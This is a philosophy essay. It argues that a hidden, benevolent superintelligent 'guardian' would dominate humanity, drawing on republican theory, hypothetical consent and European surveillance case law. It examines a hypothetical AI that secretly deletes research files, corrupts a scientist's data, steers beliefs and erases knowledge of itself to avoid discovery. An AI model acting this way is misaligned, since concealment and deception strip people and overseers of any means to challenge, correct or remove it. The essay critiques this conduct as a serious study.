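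The device is not a master because it has no discretion. Regular behaviour alone would not be enough, since a master can also be predictable. A planning superintelligence could stop every warhead for a thousand years because it decided each time that this was best. People might mistake its policy for a law of nature, but the superintelligence would change the policy if its judgement changed.

### The guardian as a loose collection of systems

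The guardian might also be many systems that separately run hospitals, power grids and news services, and whose combined effect is to keep humanity out of trouble. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019), a reply to Simpson's argument that potential gangs surround everyone, explains when a collection of agents can dominate. Shoppers move prices through their separate purchases, but they are a mere multitude, with no common will. A corporation is a group agent because it has procedures for forming judgements and purposes and acting on them over time. A consumer boycott falls somewhere in between. Lovett and Pettit call it a team, which acts together for a limited purpose.

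If the systems are like the shoppers, their combined effect on humanity is not the work of any agent, and the collection does not dominate anyone. A single system might still dominate people in its own area, for example if it could refuse them hospital treatment at will.

The systems might also be able to join forces. Lovett and Pettit discuss a slave with three masters, none of whom could interfere with him alone, though any two could together. They argue that the masters do not dominate him as a group if they lack the means to coordinate. To coordinate, each must know that the others want to act, know that this is common knowledge, and see an obvious way of going about it. People who live along a jogger's route usually do not know which of their neighbours would help to attack her, and it would be risky to ask. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early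 twentieth century might dominate a Black customer without saying anything, because they all know that if one of them told the customer to leave, the others would support the demand.

A group can dominate people even if its members do not already want to interfere with them. It is enough that, if the members did want to, they would all know it and would know at least how to get together and make a plan. Human strangers rarely meet this condition, but superintelligences in constant contact might always meet it. If so, a loose collection of them would dominate people much as a single planner would.

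This limits what people could gain from having several superintelligences. *Cognitive Comparability* suggests that systems with different objectives might check one another, which could reduce domination. Different objectives would make a joint attack on people's liberties less likely. But if the systems could easily agree to attack together, people would still depend on the systems not wanting to.

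### When the guardian would be part of the environment

People would have no master only if the guardian lacked either the agency or the self-knowledge that Pettit requires, and nobody else could redirect it. The warhead device meets both conditions once its builders are gone. What people believe about the guardian makes no difference. A stroke it causes may pass for a natural death, but so may a murder by an undetectable poison. The scale of its power makes no difference either. If it controlled the rain and chose to send a drought, it would be interfering with farmers even if they blamed the weather.

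A defender could therefore escape premise 2 by making the guardian simpler, but would have to give up most of what made it attractive. The warhead device cannot recognize a future dictator or judge whether people would consent to being saved from one. A guardian that adapts its help to what people would want, in situations its builders never foresaw, has to represent those situations and choose how to respond. That makes it a planner, and a planner this powerful is a master on Pettit's account.

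Some theorists would say that even the device might dominate, because they think social structures can dominate without any particular agent doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "labor republicans", who argued that workers were unfree before any particular boss hired them, since a few people owned the land and tools and everyone else had to work for somebody. A more recent example is a warehouse worker who cannot challenge the algorithm that sets her workload and hours. Lovett and Pettit reply that structures dominate only in a derived sense, by helping some agents dominate others. In the warehouse, the dominating agent would presumably be the employer who installed the algorithm. The warhead device does not help anyone dominate others, so on their view it remains part of the environment.

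Structural theories do not clearly count against the guardian, however. Gädeke (2019) argues that domination has a structural dimension and that we should distinguish it from opportunistic power, such as a mugger's. In her example, as Sparks and Jayaram summarize it, a mugger in a park in a sexist society does not dominate the men he could overpower. He would be punished for attacking them, and his power does not reflect any inequality of standing. The hidden guardian's power resembles the mugger's in that no law or custom gives the guardian a higher standing than human beings. But nobody could punish the guardian, so it is unclear how Gädeke's account would classify its power. Pettit does not face this difficulty, because he counts opportunistic power as domination too.

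## Whether predicting people's consent gives them control

The hidden guardian acts only when it judges that people would consent, so its defenders can argue, contrary to Premise 3, that people control it.

### Agreement that nobody gave

Philosophers appeal to hypothetical consent when they want the moral effect of agreement but cannot get actual agreement. David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) gives three examples. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and would agree to it if she were awake. A citizen never agreed to the state's authority but would have done so if he had been rational. A bystander who doesn't speak a walker's language holds him back from stepping onto an unstable bridge. The walker objects, but he would agree if he knew the bridge was unstable.

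The best-known use of hypothetical consent is John Rawls's theory of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the theory as centered on an imagined agreement among free and equal people on the basic terms of cooperation for their society. These people temporarily know nothing about their own talents, tastes and convictions. Rawls argued that they would choose his two principles of justice, and he took this as support for them.

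In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin granted that people in Rawls's original position might choose his principles, but asked why this should matter to anyone who never chose them. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, "is no contract at all". When someone signs a real contract, her signature is itself a reason to hold her to the bargain, even if it turns out badly for her.

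Dworkin illustrates this with a game of poker. In the middle of a hand, two players find that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, and the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He might well have agreed to a rule about short decks before the game, but the argument against him is that throwing the hand in is fair and sensible. If he can answer that, he doesn't also have to explain away an agreement he never made. And if he would have agreed only because he badly wanted to play and the other player insisted, his imagined agreement gives him no reason to give up the pot.

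In another of Dworkin's examples, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable, and no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The guardian, like the bystander at the bridge, usually acts on what people would accept if they knew more. This seems easier to defend than holding people to what they would have accepted in ignorance.

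Dworkin also allows an exception that helps the guardian. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and there is every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, this helps to justify giving him one, even if he later condemns the doctor for it. He was already inclined to agree at the time, so he loses nothing by not being consulted. The doctor cannot ask the man, whereas the guardian could ask people at any time if it were willing to reveal itself. This weakens the defence that humanity is always in the man's position. Even where the exception applies, it concerns only whether the doctor treated the man fairly, and a doctor who correctly guesses a patient's wishes still makes the decision himself.

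### Deep commitments and the last word

Dworkin's poker example suggests that hypothetical consent is only a sign of other reasons. Enoch turns this worry into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Suppose the transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent, and she would consent because she wants to go on living. Then the transfusion is permissible because she wants to go on living, and her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the justification. If this is right, the guardian could stop predicting consent and consider people's reasons directly.

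Enoch accepts every step except the last. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, but several different structures would have the same effect, so a biologist may explain more by mentioning solubility than by mentioning any one structure. Similarly, the patient might consent because she fears death, loves her children or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whichever of these reasons she has, what matters is that she would consent. Enoch thinks this works best when the imagined change is modest, such as waking the patient up or telling the walker about the bridge. Asking what someone would accept if he were rational may amount to asking what there is good reason to accept.

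Enoch compares two unconscious patients to find out why hypothetical consent sometimes matters. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions, and the other is terrified of needles. Both would refuse a transfusion if they were awake, and we can suppose both would accept one if they were fully rational. It still seems worse to give the transfusion to the Christian Scientist. Her refusal comes from a commitment she endorses and regards as part of who she is, while the other patient may see his fear as something to get over. Enoch concludes that consent can protect a value he calls *nonalienation*, which is roughly that a person's life goes according to her own deep commitments. Treating someone as she would wish can respect this value even if nobody asks her.

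Consent can also protect *sovereignty*, which means having the final say on matters that are one's own to decide. Enoch imagines asking his daughter for the salt, which she refuses to pass because she worries about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, so her refusal does not threaten nonalienation, but how much salt he eats is his decision. Even if he would have decided otherwise under better conditions, that does not override his request. Hypothetical consent therefore cannot satisfy a concern for sovereignty.

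A hidden guardian could respect nonalienation, perhaps better than any human government. It could learn which wishes a person endorses and which she would be glad to lose, then leave the Christian Scientist alone and help the man who is afraid of needles. But it could not give people sovereignty, because it would always have the final say. Enoch thinks sovereignty matters especially in politics. He concedes that fitting everyone's deep commitments would count in favour of a political arrangement. But a dictatorship that did this without giving people any say would still be a dictatorship, and he calls hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority hopeless.

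One of his examples supports the guardian's case a little more. Someone who corrects an apparent mistake in a composer's written score may be respecting her sovereignty as well as her deeper aims. Preventing an accidental nuclear war might be similar, since nobody decided to start one, but killing a dictator who knows exactly what he wants would not be. The comparison is also limited because people cannot undo a correction they never hear about, while the composer can restore the original note if she meant it.

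Enoch leaves open how sovereignty and nonalienation are related. Both may matter independently, or sovereignty may matter only because people who have the last word usually end up living by their own commitments. If the second view is right, people would have much less to complain about under a guardian that guaranteed nonalienation. Republicans have to reject that view, since a slave with a kindly master might also live entirely by his own commitments.

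### Choosing the question

There is no fact about what people would consent to until someone settles what they know when they answer, how far their judgement is improved, and what happens if they disagree. The argument so far rests on the assumption that this fact already exists and that the guardian only has to discover it.

Suppose a laboratory is developing viruses that kill crop pests, and the guardian foresees that the same method would let a small group of people start a pandemic. It could divert the research by deleting some files and redirecting a grant. Suppose also that it predicts, with perfect accuracy, how many people would accept the diversion under different conditions. If they were fully informed about the research and its dangers, 96% would accept it. With their present beliefs, 71% would. If they learned that a hidden guardian was making the decision, only 40% would.

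The guardian also needs a rule for disagreement. The table gives the result for each question under three possible rules.

| Condition under which people answer | Would accept | Simple majority | Three-quarters | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed about the research | 96% | Divert | Divert | Leave alone |
| Present beliefs | 71% | Divert | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Told that a guardian decides | 40% | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

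The guardian never makes a false prediction, yet it diverts the research in three of the nine cases and leaves it alone in six. The answer therefore depends on the question and the rule, and the guardian controls the answer because it picks both.

The guardian gets 96% on the first question only by telling the imaginary people all about the viruses and nothing about itself. A defender might say that this question is obviously the best because informed consent is better than uninformed consent, but people who were fully informed about everything would also know about the guardian. The defender can reply that the question is only about the research, so who makes the decision is irrelevant. But it matters to the people concerned, since at least 56% of them would accept the diversion if they were fully informed about the research and refuse it if they learned that a guardian was deciding.

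These people need not be confused. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Whether he would say yes is a separate question from whether he minds not being asked. Enoch suggests that in such cases we might ask what an ideal adviser who knows what the colleague is actually like would recommend on his behalf. This would be a fourth question for the guardian, and the answer would depend on how much weight the adviser gave to people's dislike of secret rule.

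Some of the 40% might welcome a guardian, while others might accept its decision only because they could see no way to stop it. The second group would be like Dworkin's poker player, who would have agreed to a rule because his opponent insisted. A guardian that counted their acceptance as consent would be treating its own power as evidence that they agreed.

Imagining people with better judgement raises a similar difficulty. The guardian might correct only their arithmetic, or it might also remove their fears, their party loyalties or their religion. If it asked what fully rational versions of them would want, it could override the Christian Scientist's refusal of medical treatment as easily as that of the man who is afraid of needles. The more it improves the people it imagines, the more their answers reflect its own idea of good judgement.

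Rawls also chose the conditions under which his imaginary parties decide, and Dworkin argues that those conditions affect the result. The parties choose cautious principles because they don't know their own talents, and some real people who know theirs might prefer to take more risks. But Rawls published his conditions, gave reasons for them and invited readers to disagree, which many did, whereas nobody can argue with the guardian about which question it chose.

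In every version, the people who would refuse cannot vote against the diversion, appeal against it or campaign to reverse it. They make up 4%, 29% or 60% of the public, depending on the question. Neither can the researchers whose files vanish do any of these things, and they are far too few to change any of the percentages, even if all of them would refuse.

Rousseau thought outvoted citizens could still regard a law as expressing their own will, since the vote would show them that they had been mistaken about the general will. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, replies that a minority has no reason to think this unless it accepts a dubious doctrine about people's "real" or "true" will. The guardian would need such a doctrine even more, since it overrides people without holding a vote. The 71% do not control the guardian either. They happen to get what they would have chosen,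 but their agreement is only predicted, and they could not withdraw it if they changed their minds about letting the guardian decide.

### Accurate prediction as a form of control

The strongest reply is that people can control the guardian without having agreed to anything, as long as its actions depend on their views. Suppose the guardian always does what a simple majority would support given their present beliefs, and never makes a mistake. If a reassuring report about the laboratory lowered support for the diversion from 71% to 45%, the guardian would leave the files alone. If support recovered, it would act. Its behaviour would follow public opinion more closely than any elected government's does, with no lobbyists or broken promises. Since people could change what it does by changing their minds, they would seem to be directing it already, even if they don't know it.

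This reply comes close to meeting Pettit's own standard for control. Pettit (2013) holds in *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, that people control a state to the extent that they have individualized, unconditioned and efficacious influence that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. The guardian could make people's influence individualized by giving everyone's wishes equal weight. Their influence would be efficacious, because it would determine what the guardian did. Most of them might find the direction acceptable, although the 40% figure casts doubt on this. But their influence would not be unconditioned, because it would depend on the guardian's willingness to go along with it.

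As Simpson explains, in Pettit's theory one person controls another only if her ability to direct him is "modally robust", meaning that it would survive a wide range of changes in circumstances, including a change in his will. If the public's wishes change while the guardian's policy stays the same, the guardian acts differently, but if its policy changes, the public's wishes may stop making any difference. So the guardian decides whether people's wishes count, and those wishes cannot compel it to keep counting them.

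Pettit applies the same reasoning to an imaginary committee that governs a state. Its members justify every decision by standards that all the citizens recognize as relevant, so the citizens can't complain about its grounds. They can still complain about its power, because however sensitive the committee is to their standards, it "is not forced to" follow them. The committee therefore dominates the citizens, and so does the guardian, which is such a committee with better information.

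A defender could object that this asks too much, since all control depends on somebody's willingness to cooperate. Even Bob, who holds the key to Andrea's alcohol cabinet on her terms, could refuse to return it when the day's notice is up. She could then presumably go to the police or call a locksmith. Without any such remedy, she would depend on his continuing to honour her instructions, and republicans should say that she had a master. They can therefore consistently reply that they require only some recourse if the powerful person disobeys, not that he be unable to disobey, and that the guardian fails this requirement since people have no recourse against it.

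Pettit also considers a version of the reply in which no will could change, because the state takes its direction from a robot that has no will and is designed to do everything citizens wish. He dismisses this partly because he thinks no robot could keep adjusting the law as technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests changed. That reason looks weak against a superintelligence, which could presumably do so better than a parliament. His stronger reason is that someone has to decide whether to introduce the robot, and unless people can later question whether to keep it, each new generation will be subject to the will of those who introduced it. Tracking people's wishes accurately does not answer this objection, because a robot might carry out every wish they have about taxes or research and still leave them no way to replace it.

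The guardian could respond to this point by also tracking people's wishes about its own existence, and leaving if a majority would want it gone. In the example, 60% would refuse the diversion if they learned that a guardian was deciding, so a guardian following this standard might already have to resign, or at least stop making such decisions. If it stayed, its defenders could no longer say that it did whatever people wanted. Even if it left, people would get their way only because it had chosen to apply the standard to itself.

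The reply also has less force if the guardian acts on what people would think if they were fully informed. Suppose a public campaign lowers support for the diversion, based on present beliefs, from 71% to 30%, but the share who would support it if fully informed stays at 96%. The guardian goes ahead even though people have changed their minds. For people to direct it by changing their minds, it would have to follow their present beliefs, including the mistaken ones, and give up much of the advantage of knowing more than they do. The defender therefore cannot claim both that the guardian corrects people's mistakes and that their current wishes determine what it does.

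Even a guardian that followed people's present beliefs could influence those beliefs. Tegmark's protector god plants ideas in people's minds while they sleep, and a guardian with the same ability could raise support for the diversion from 71% to 90% before acting on it. Its actions would then match public opinion perfectly, but it would have helped shape that opinion. A defender can stipulate that the guardian never does this, but that would be one more restraint the guardian imposes on itself.

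The republican answer succeeds against the claim that accurate prediction gives people control. People's wishes do influence the guardian's behaviour, but the guardian can end that influence, and people cannot stop it from doing so. The answer assumes that the guardian can choose to stop following their wishes, so it would need further support against a guardian that could not stop. The influence still has value, because anyone who had to live under a guardian would have good reason to prefer one that followed people's wishes to one that ignored them, just as a slave has good reason to prefer a kindly master.

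## Being dominated without knowing it

The argument so far does not depend on the guardian being hidden, since a superintelligence that ruled openly, with the same power and the same habit of predicting people's consent, would dominate them too. But hiding does change life under the guardian, at first sight for the better.

### Fear, flattery and the eyeball test

Republicans have long complained that domination damages people's characters. *Freedom as Antipower* (Pettit, 1996) collects some of these complaints. John Milton deplored the endless bowing and flattery that he thought inevitable under a monarchy. Sidney held that slavery naturally produces meanness of spirit and flattery. Mary Wollstonecraft complained that women who depended on their husbands became cunning and petty. But the dominated people in these examples know whose favour they need. People who don't know that a hidden guardian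 exists have no reason to bow to it or scheme to get round it, so they could be as frank and proud as anyone else.

Sparrow's prediction that people would pander to a superintelligence fails when they don't know it exists, and so does his use of the eyeball test. He uses the test to find out whether people feel dominated, and he treats that feeling as good evidence that they are, because he assumes people usually have an accurate sense of their relationships. But people under a hidden guardian don't know about their most unequal relationship. Every pair of them could pass the test, happily looking one another in the eye, while the guardian had power over them all. If the guardian has secretly removed a few bullies, they may even have better grounds for passing it than before.

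Pettit's own version of the test is harder to cheat, because it depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, whatever they feel. But "good reason" can mean two things. If someone has poisoned a woman's soup, there is a good reason for her not to eat it, even if she is unaware of it. If only the reasons people are aware of count, everyone under the guardian passes the test, and a master could free his slaves by hiding well enough. Pettit must therefore mean the reasons that exist whether or not people are aware of them. A defender can still ask why anyone has reason to fear a guardian that will never hurt them. We can't answer without first deciding whether kindly power is objectionable, which the test was supposed to help us decide.

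Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, points out that failing the eyeball test may be a symptom of domination but is not domination itself. People living under the guardian lack this symptom, so republicans have to show in some other way that they are dominated.

### Common knowledge and its exception

In the 1996 article, Pettit argues that where one agent can interfere with another at will and with impunity, people will usually know it, and will know that everyone else knows it. People have a pressing interest in finding out who has power over them, and the usual sources of power, such as physical strength, money, political office or being the only doctor in the district, are easy to see. Pettit allows one exception, for people who can secretly manipulate others by rigging the options others have, what they expect from those options, or what happens when they choose one.

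Pettit holds that people generally know about domination, but he makes an exception for hidden manipulators, and the hidden guardian fits this exception better than any human conspirator. Such manipulators still dominate, because having the power is enough. Yet much of the article's account of why domination is bad to live with depends on common knowledge. The weak cannot look the strong in the eye because each side knows about the power and knows that the other knows. Without that knowledge, the inequality is real but doesn't affect how people behave towards each other.

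Hiding also stops people from challenging the guardian, because they don't know it exists. Pettit considers a powerful person who is a kind of saint. If the saint accepts that others may challenge and rebuke him, perhaps because he lives by a code of honour, then he cannot interfere with complete impunity, and he dominates people somewhat less. If he merely has harmless inclinations, he dominates them as much as ever. A guardian that ruled openly could make its power less intense in this way, by letting people hold it to its principles.

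Thirty years later, in *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit deals with the unaware victim directly. Someone may learn only afterwards that another agent had power over her basic liberties during some period of her life. Pettit says she will then recognize that she was badly placed at the time and did not enjoy full freedom. He also says that good laws protect people against domination simply by being there, as antibodies make someone immune to a disease whether or not she knows she has them. If people can be secure without knowing it, they can presumably also be insecure without knowing it.

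Pettit is probably right that people who discovered the guardian would be dismayed, but their dismay would not by itself show that they had been unfree. Suppose a tenant moves out after ten years and then learns that her landlord had a spare key to her flat all along and never used it. She may well be upset, even though he can no longer walk in on her. She might be upset because of what could have happened, because he had no business keeping a key without telling her, or because for ten years she had privacy only by his choice. Republicans need her to be upset for the last reason. If we suppose that the landlord would never have considered using the key, and had it only because a locksmith cut one too many, the other two reasons mostly disappear, and only some people would still mind.

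### Kolodny's rival complaint

Niko Kolodny believes republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the more basic complaint is about being inferior to another person in a social hierarchy. According to his *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, relations of inferiority are ongoing, rank one party above the other, and hold only between individual, natural persons.

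Pettit adds that, for Kolodny, the inequality must also register with the people involved. In Kolodny's example, Hyman has power over Loman. Hyman subordinates Loman if he uses that power, or if he welcomes it and perhaps exploits it by accepting gifts meant to placate him. Loman can also subordinate himself by submitting, whether out of fear or merely out of gratitude that Hyman leaves him alone. Otherwise, Loman has less power than Hyman but is not his inferior.

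Kolodny thinks such inequalities are less objectionable when something tempers them, such as when they are brief, limited to a few matters or easy to escape. Nothing like this tempers the guardian's power, which is permanent, extends to everything people do and leaves them nowhere else to go. But people are unaware of it, and the guardian is not a natural person, so on Kolodny's account it does not subordinate them. The table compares the guardian with other rulers whose power nobody controls.

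| Ruler | Do people register the power? | Is the ruler a natural person? | Domination? | Subordination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A king who rules openly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A human being who rules in secret | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A superintelligence that rules openly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The hidden guardian | No | No | Yes | No |

Both conditions can be disputed. Kolodny restricts subordination to natural persons partly because he thinks ranking an individual below a collective body, such as a state, would be a kind of category mistake. Ranking an individual below a single artificial mind, which many people would readily call their superior, is less obviously a mistake.

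The requirement that people register the inequality may also be weaker than Pettit suggests. In *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Valliere, citing Kolodny's own book, considers people who discover that they used to be someone's inferiors without knowing it. At least some of them would complain about the time before the discovery. Since nobody was looking down on them then, they must be complaining about the inequality of power and authority itself. If Kolodny accepts this, unrecognized inferiority can be objectionable, and the secret human ruler in the table may subordinate people. The hidden guardian still would not, unless Kolodny also gave up the restriction to natural persons.

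The hidden guardian is a useful case for this dispute because it has unchecked power over people without anyone being recognized as inferior. The usual examples, slavery and caste, don't separate the two complaints because, as the philosopher Jake Zuehl remarks in a passage that Pettit quotes, many things are wrong with them at once. Slaves live under unchecked power and everybody treats them as inferior, so either theory can explain why slavery is terrible. Anyone who is sure that people have a serious complaint against an idle guardian has a reason to side with Pettit over Kolodny, and the reverse is true for anyone who is sure that they have none.

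Kolodny cannot complain of inferiority on behalf of people whom the guardian leaves alone, but he may have other objections. He grants that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, although he finds inferiority more clearly so. He also thinks people have claims against invasion of their person and property, so he can object when the guardian causes a stroke or deletes a researcher's files.

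Pettit can keep the complaint but loses much of its traditional support. He illustrates the difference between the two theories with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Nora's problem is subordination, Torvald can solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her, perhaps even regretting the power the law gives him, but if her problem is domination, the law has to change. The guardian is like a Torvald Nora has never heard of, and republicans must say that she still has a problem, even though nothing in her marriage, behaviour or moods would ever reveal it.

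### Unfree without feeling unfree

Many people will object that if domination neither harms anyone nor makes anyone anxious, then nobody has anything to complain about, and republicans have merely given an unpleasant name to a state no worse than any other.

Laborde would reject the idea that freedom depends on how people feel. She writes that a slave who is happily unaware of his position is still unfree, and that a free person who mistakenly thinks she is a slave is still free. Otherwise slaves could become freer by changing what they want. This is close to Berlin's argument about the prisoner who learns to like his cell, and it extends easily to ignorance, which takes even less effort than learning to like the cell. The argument does not fully answer the objection, because the prisoner is locked in, whereas the idle guardian has not taken away any options. But it does show that not feeling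 unfree is little evidence of being free.

The objection is stronger when it is about how bad domination is. Laborde argues that feeling unfree can make a person less free, so a slave who knows his position is less free than one who does not. Her example is a lodger whose landlord could evict her at any time. The lodger worries, avoids making friends in the neighbourhood and keeps looking for other rooms, so the threat affects everything she does. On this view, the guardian helps people by hiding, since they would be less free if they knew about it.

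That is an awkward result, because it seems to mean that a master could make his slaves a little freer by hiding the deeds of ownership. Laborde can accept it, since the slaves would still be unfree. But knowledge also gives people options. A lodger who knows she may be evicted can save money, look for a better contract or campaign for a change in the law, and a slave who knows he is a slave can try to escape. Whether knowing makes someone less free overall depends on how these options compare with those she gives up out of worry. People who learned about an all-powerful guardian might gain very little, but that is because the guardian is so powerful.

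Laborde's remarks do not quite settle the guardian's case, because her definition of domination excludes it. She defines domination as subjection to a "robustly empowered will", and she has human wills in mind. Even a benevolent slave owner can count on other masters, the courts and public opinion to back him if he turns cruel, and everybody knows this. She sets aside what she calls fantastical dominators, whose more than human abilities would make such support unnecessary. Her ignorant slave therefore lives among people who know he is a slave, and someone could tell him, whereas nobody under the guardian would know enough to tell anyone else.

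She also argues that people can learn from experience that they are unfree. When Black parents in the United States teach their children how to behave around armed police, they pass on knowledge of a danger that official statistics may miss and that more privileged people often deny. People under a hidden guardian have no similar knowledge to pass on. If one family loses a father to a stroke and another loses a business because an order went astray, they have no reason to compare their experiences, since each thinks it had bad luck.

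A better reply to the objection is to ask why nobody feels dominated. Pettit notes in the 1996 article that Torvald knows he has power over Nora and believes it does her good, but it never occurs to him that she might find it degrading. Tegmark's protector god does not have this excuse, because it hides so that people can go on feeling that they control their own lives, which means it expects them to mind if they find out. When it then points to their contentment as evidence that they have no complaint, it is relying on contentment it produced by keeping them ignorant.

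This reply does not prove that unfelt domination is a serious evil. People hide things from one another out of tact, and we do not always think worse of them for it. Republicans could reasonably concede that domination is less bad when nobody feels it than when everybody does, while maintaining that it is still bad. The concession barely weakens their position in principle, but it will matter when we weigh the loss of freedom against the benefits the guardian provides.

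### Silence, deception and steering

The discussion so far has treated concealment as a feature of the guardian's power. But concealment may also be a way of interfering with people, since Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as interference. A hidden guardian might keep silent about itself, deceive people, or steer what they think and want, and some of these are more objectionable than others.

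Silence is the least troubling way to stay hidden. A man who owns a gun and doesn't mention it to his neighbours has not misled them. But Pettit thinks an omission can be interference if it leaves someone worse off than the context entitles us to expect. His example is a pharmacist who refuses, for no good reason, to sell a medicine that somebody urgently needs. People expect a state to publish its laws, so a government that ruled in secret might interfere with its citizens by keeping quiet. It is less clear what people could expect a machine to disclose if it holds no office.

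Republicans should not count the guardian's silence as interference in itself. The silence could be said to misrepresent every option people have, because they think they are speaking their minds when they are in fact speaking their minds with the guardian's permission. On Pettit's account, two versions of an act are different options only if the difference matters to the person choosing or conventionally counts as mattering, and this difference would matter to a great many people. But by this argument, any secret power would interfere in all the choices it covered merely by being secret, so its holder could not have the power without using it. Republicans began by insisting that a master can take away freedom without interfering, and they should not give up that distinction just to add one more complaint about the guardian.

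Deception is a clearer case of interference. When the guardian deletes a researcher's files, it already interferes with her by removing an option. If it also makes the loss look like a disk failure, she may spend a year rebuilding the work, not knowing that the guardian would delete it again. Misleading her about whether she can start over is a further interference. In Tegmark's story, the system also erases people's knowledge of it, which deceives everyone about who is in charge.

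A guardian that is determined to stay hidden can hardly avoid deceiving people. Suppose an astronomer picks up a signal that the guardian uses to coordinate its sensors. The guardian can let her discover what the signal is, or it can corrupt her data and leave an innocent explanation. So even a guardian that otherwise never acts can leave history exactly as it would have been only if nobody ever comes close to finding it.

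Secrecy also gives people who reject the republican theory a reason to object. On Carter and Kramer's method, a guardian committed to secrecy removes a combination of actions, because it would stop anyone about to expose it. People cannot both investigate who has power over them and find the answer, and this is true even if nobody ever tries. Berlin could say much the same, since a door that will shut as soon as someone reaches for it is not really open. The loss is small if we only count options, but people would have special reason to want this one.

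Steering means changing what people believe or want without giving them reasons. Instead of faking an explanation for the signal, the guardian might make the astronomer lose interest in it. This is worse than deception in one respect. If she had been deceived, a colleague could correct her by showing her the original data, but if she had stopped caring, she might not bother to look.

In the 1996 article, Pettit counts deceptive or non-rational shaping of people's beliefs and desires as interference if it is a more or less deliberate attempt to worsen their choice situation. Giving a sleeping inventor a useful idea may not meet this condition, but putting the astronomer off her discovery does, even though the guardian means well. Pettit says that someone who deliberately occupies the only telephone box to stop another person making a call interferes with that person, even if he is within his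 rights. Someone who stops an attacker likewise interferes with the attacker.

The guardian's own rule about consent should apply to its deceptions too, so it needs the astronomer's imagined consent to having her data corrupted, as well as the public's consent to whatever it is protecting. People sometimes agree to be deceived. Patients join drug trials knowing that they may get a placebo, but they also know that the trial exists and when it will end. Someone might well agree to have dangerous research diverted and still refuse to be misled for the rest of her life about who diverted it.

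### Secret surveillance before the European Court of Human Rights

Courts have had to decide whether people can complain about a secret power when they cannot show that anyone has used it on them. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights considered a German law that let the authorities open letters and listen to telephone calls without always telling the people concerned. The applicants could not prove that anyone had spied on them. The government stated that nobody had, and argued that they were therefore not victims.

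The judges disagreed, reasoning that if the authorities could prevent challenges to surveillance by keeping it secret, people might lose their right to private correspondence without ever finding out. The Court found it "unacceptable" that someone could lose the protection of a right simply because she was kept unaware of its violation. It let the applicants complain about the existence of the law, regardless of the government's assurance that nobody had spied on them.

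The same question arose in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov, a journalist, chaired the St Petersburg branch of a foundation that monitored media freedom. Russian law allowed the security services to intercept anyone's mobile calls, and the people affected usually never learned of it. The government said that it had never intercepted his calls and that he had no proof that it had. Some of the Court's earlier decisions had required a reasonable likelihood of surveillance, while others had required only a law that permitted it.

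The judges settled on a rule under which they ask first whether the law could affect the applicant at all, and then whether people who suspect surveillance have an effective remedy in their own country. If such a remedy exists, the applicant must show that something about his situation puts him at potential risk; otherwise he does not have to show any risk. Zakharov did not have to, because Russian law gave him no effective remedy. The Council of Europe lists the outcome as a violation, on the ground that the Russian guarantees against arbitrariness were inadequate and ineffective.

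This looks much like the republican view, and *A new approach to the right to privacy* (2018) explicitly makes the connection. It contrasts the traditional approach, which focuses on a particular infringement, with the principle of non-domination, which focuses on power relations and the potential for abuse. It suggests that the Court seems to accept the republican approach in complex cases about data.

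The resemblance has limits, however. Part of the Court's reasoning in both cases depends on people knowing about the law. The Court says that a "menace of surveillance" hampers free communication among users of the post and telephone. People who know that the police may be listening will be careful about what they say, but nobody is careful because of a guardian they don't know exists. The argument that secrecy must not put a power beyond challenge applies much better to the guardian, since it concerns people who know nothing about what is being done to them. Even so, the Court was deciding who may bring a complaint, and it did not claim that all of these people had suffered a violation.

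The German applicants lost. The Court accepted that a democracy sometimes needs secret surveillance and that telling every target afterwards could defeat its purpose, but it required adequate safeguards against abuse. German officials needed factual grounds for suspecting someone of a serious offence, and each order lapsed after three months unless they applied again. A minister had to report to a board of five members of parliament, including members of the opposition, and to an independent commission that could end any surveillance it found illegal or unnecessary. The targets could be left unaware of the surveillance because others knew about it and could act to protect them. Nobody can protect people under the hidden guardian in this way, because it keeps its secret from everyone.

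## Whether people could control a guardian they do not know about

Republicans do not object to every power that can force people to do things. They accept that a state taxes, fines and imprisons its citizens, because people need its laws to protect them from private masters. In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit argues that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share equally in controlling those who run it. A defender of the hidden guardian can reasonably argue that a superintelligence might not dominate people either, so long as it meets the terms that republicans set for states.

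### Contestation in place of consent

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that a state's power is acceptable only if it is open to contestation. People must be able to challenge a decision that goes against their interests as they see them, through a channel that can change it. They need not have agreed to the decision beforehand, although many philosophers have thought that a state's power requires consent.

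Pettit later explained what is wrong with relying on consent. If every citizen had to agree to every law, each would have a veto and no state could function. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau therefore asked for unanimous agreement only on a way of making laws, such as majority rule. Unanimity on that is no easier to get, and it wouldn't be enough, because people can agree to have a master. A foreigner in the ancient world who agreed to become a slave in return for being taken to live in Rome would still be a slave. Treating people as consenting to a state because they stay in it doesn't help either, because nobody can count on another country letting them in, and if every state dominated its members, moving would only let people choose their master.

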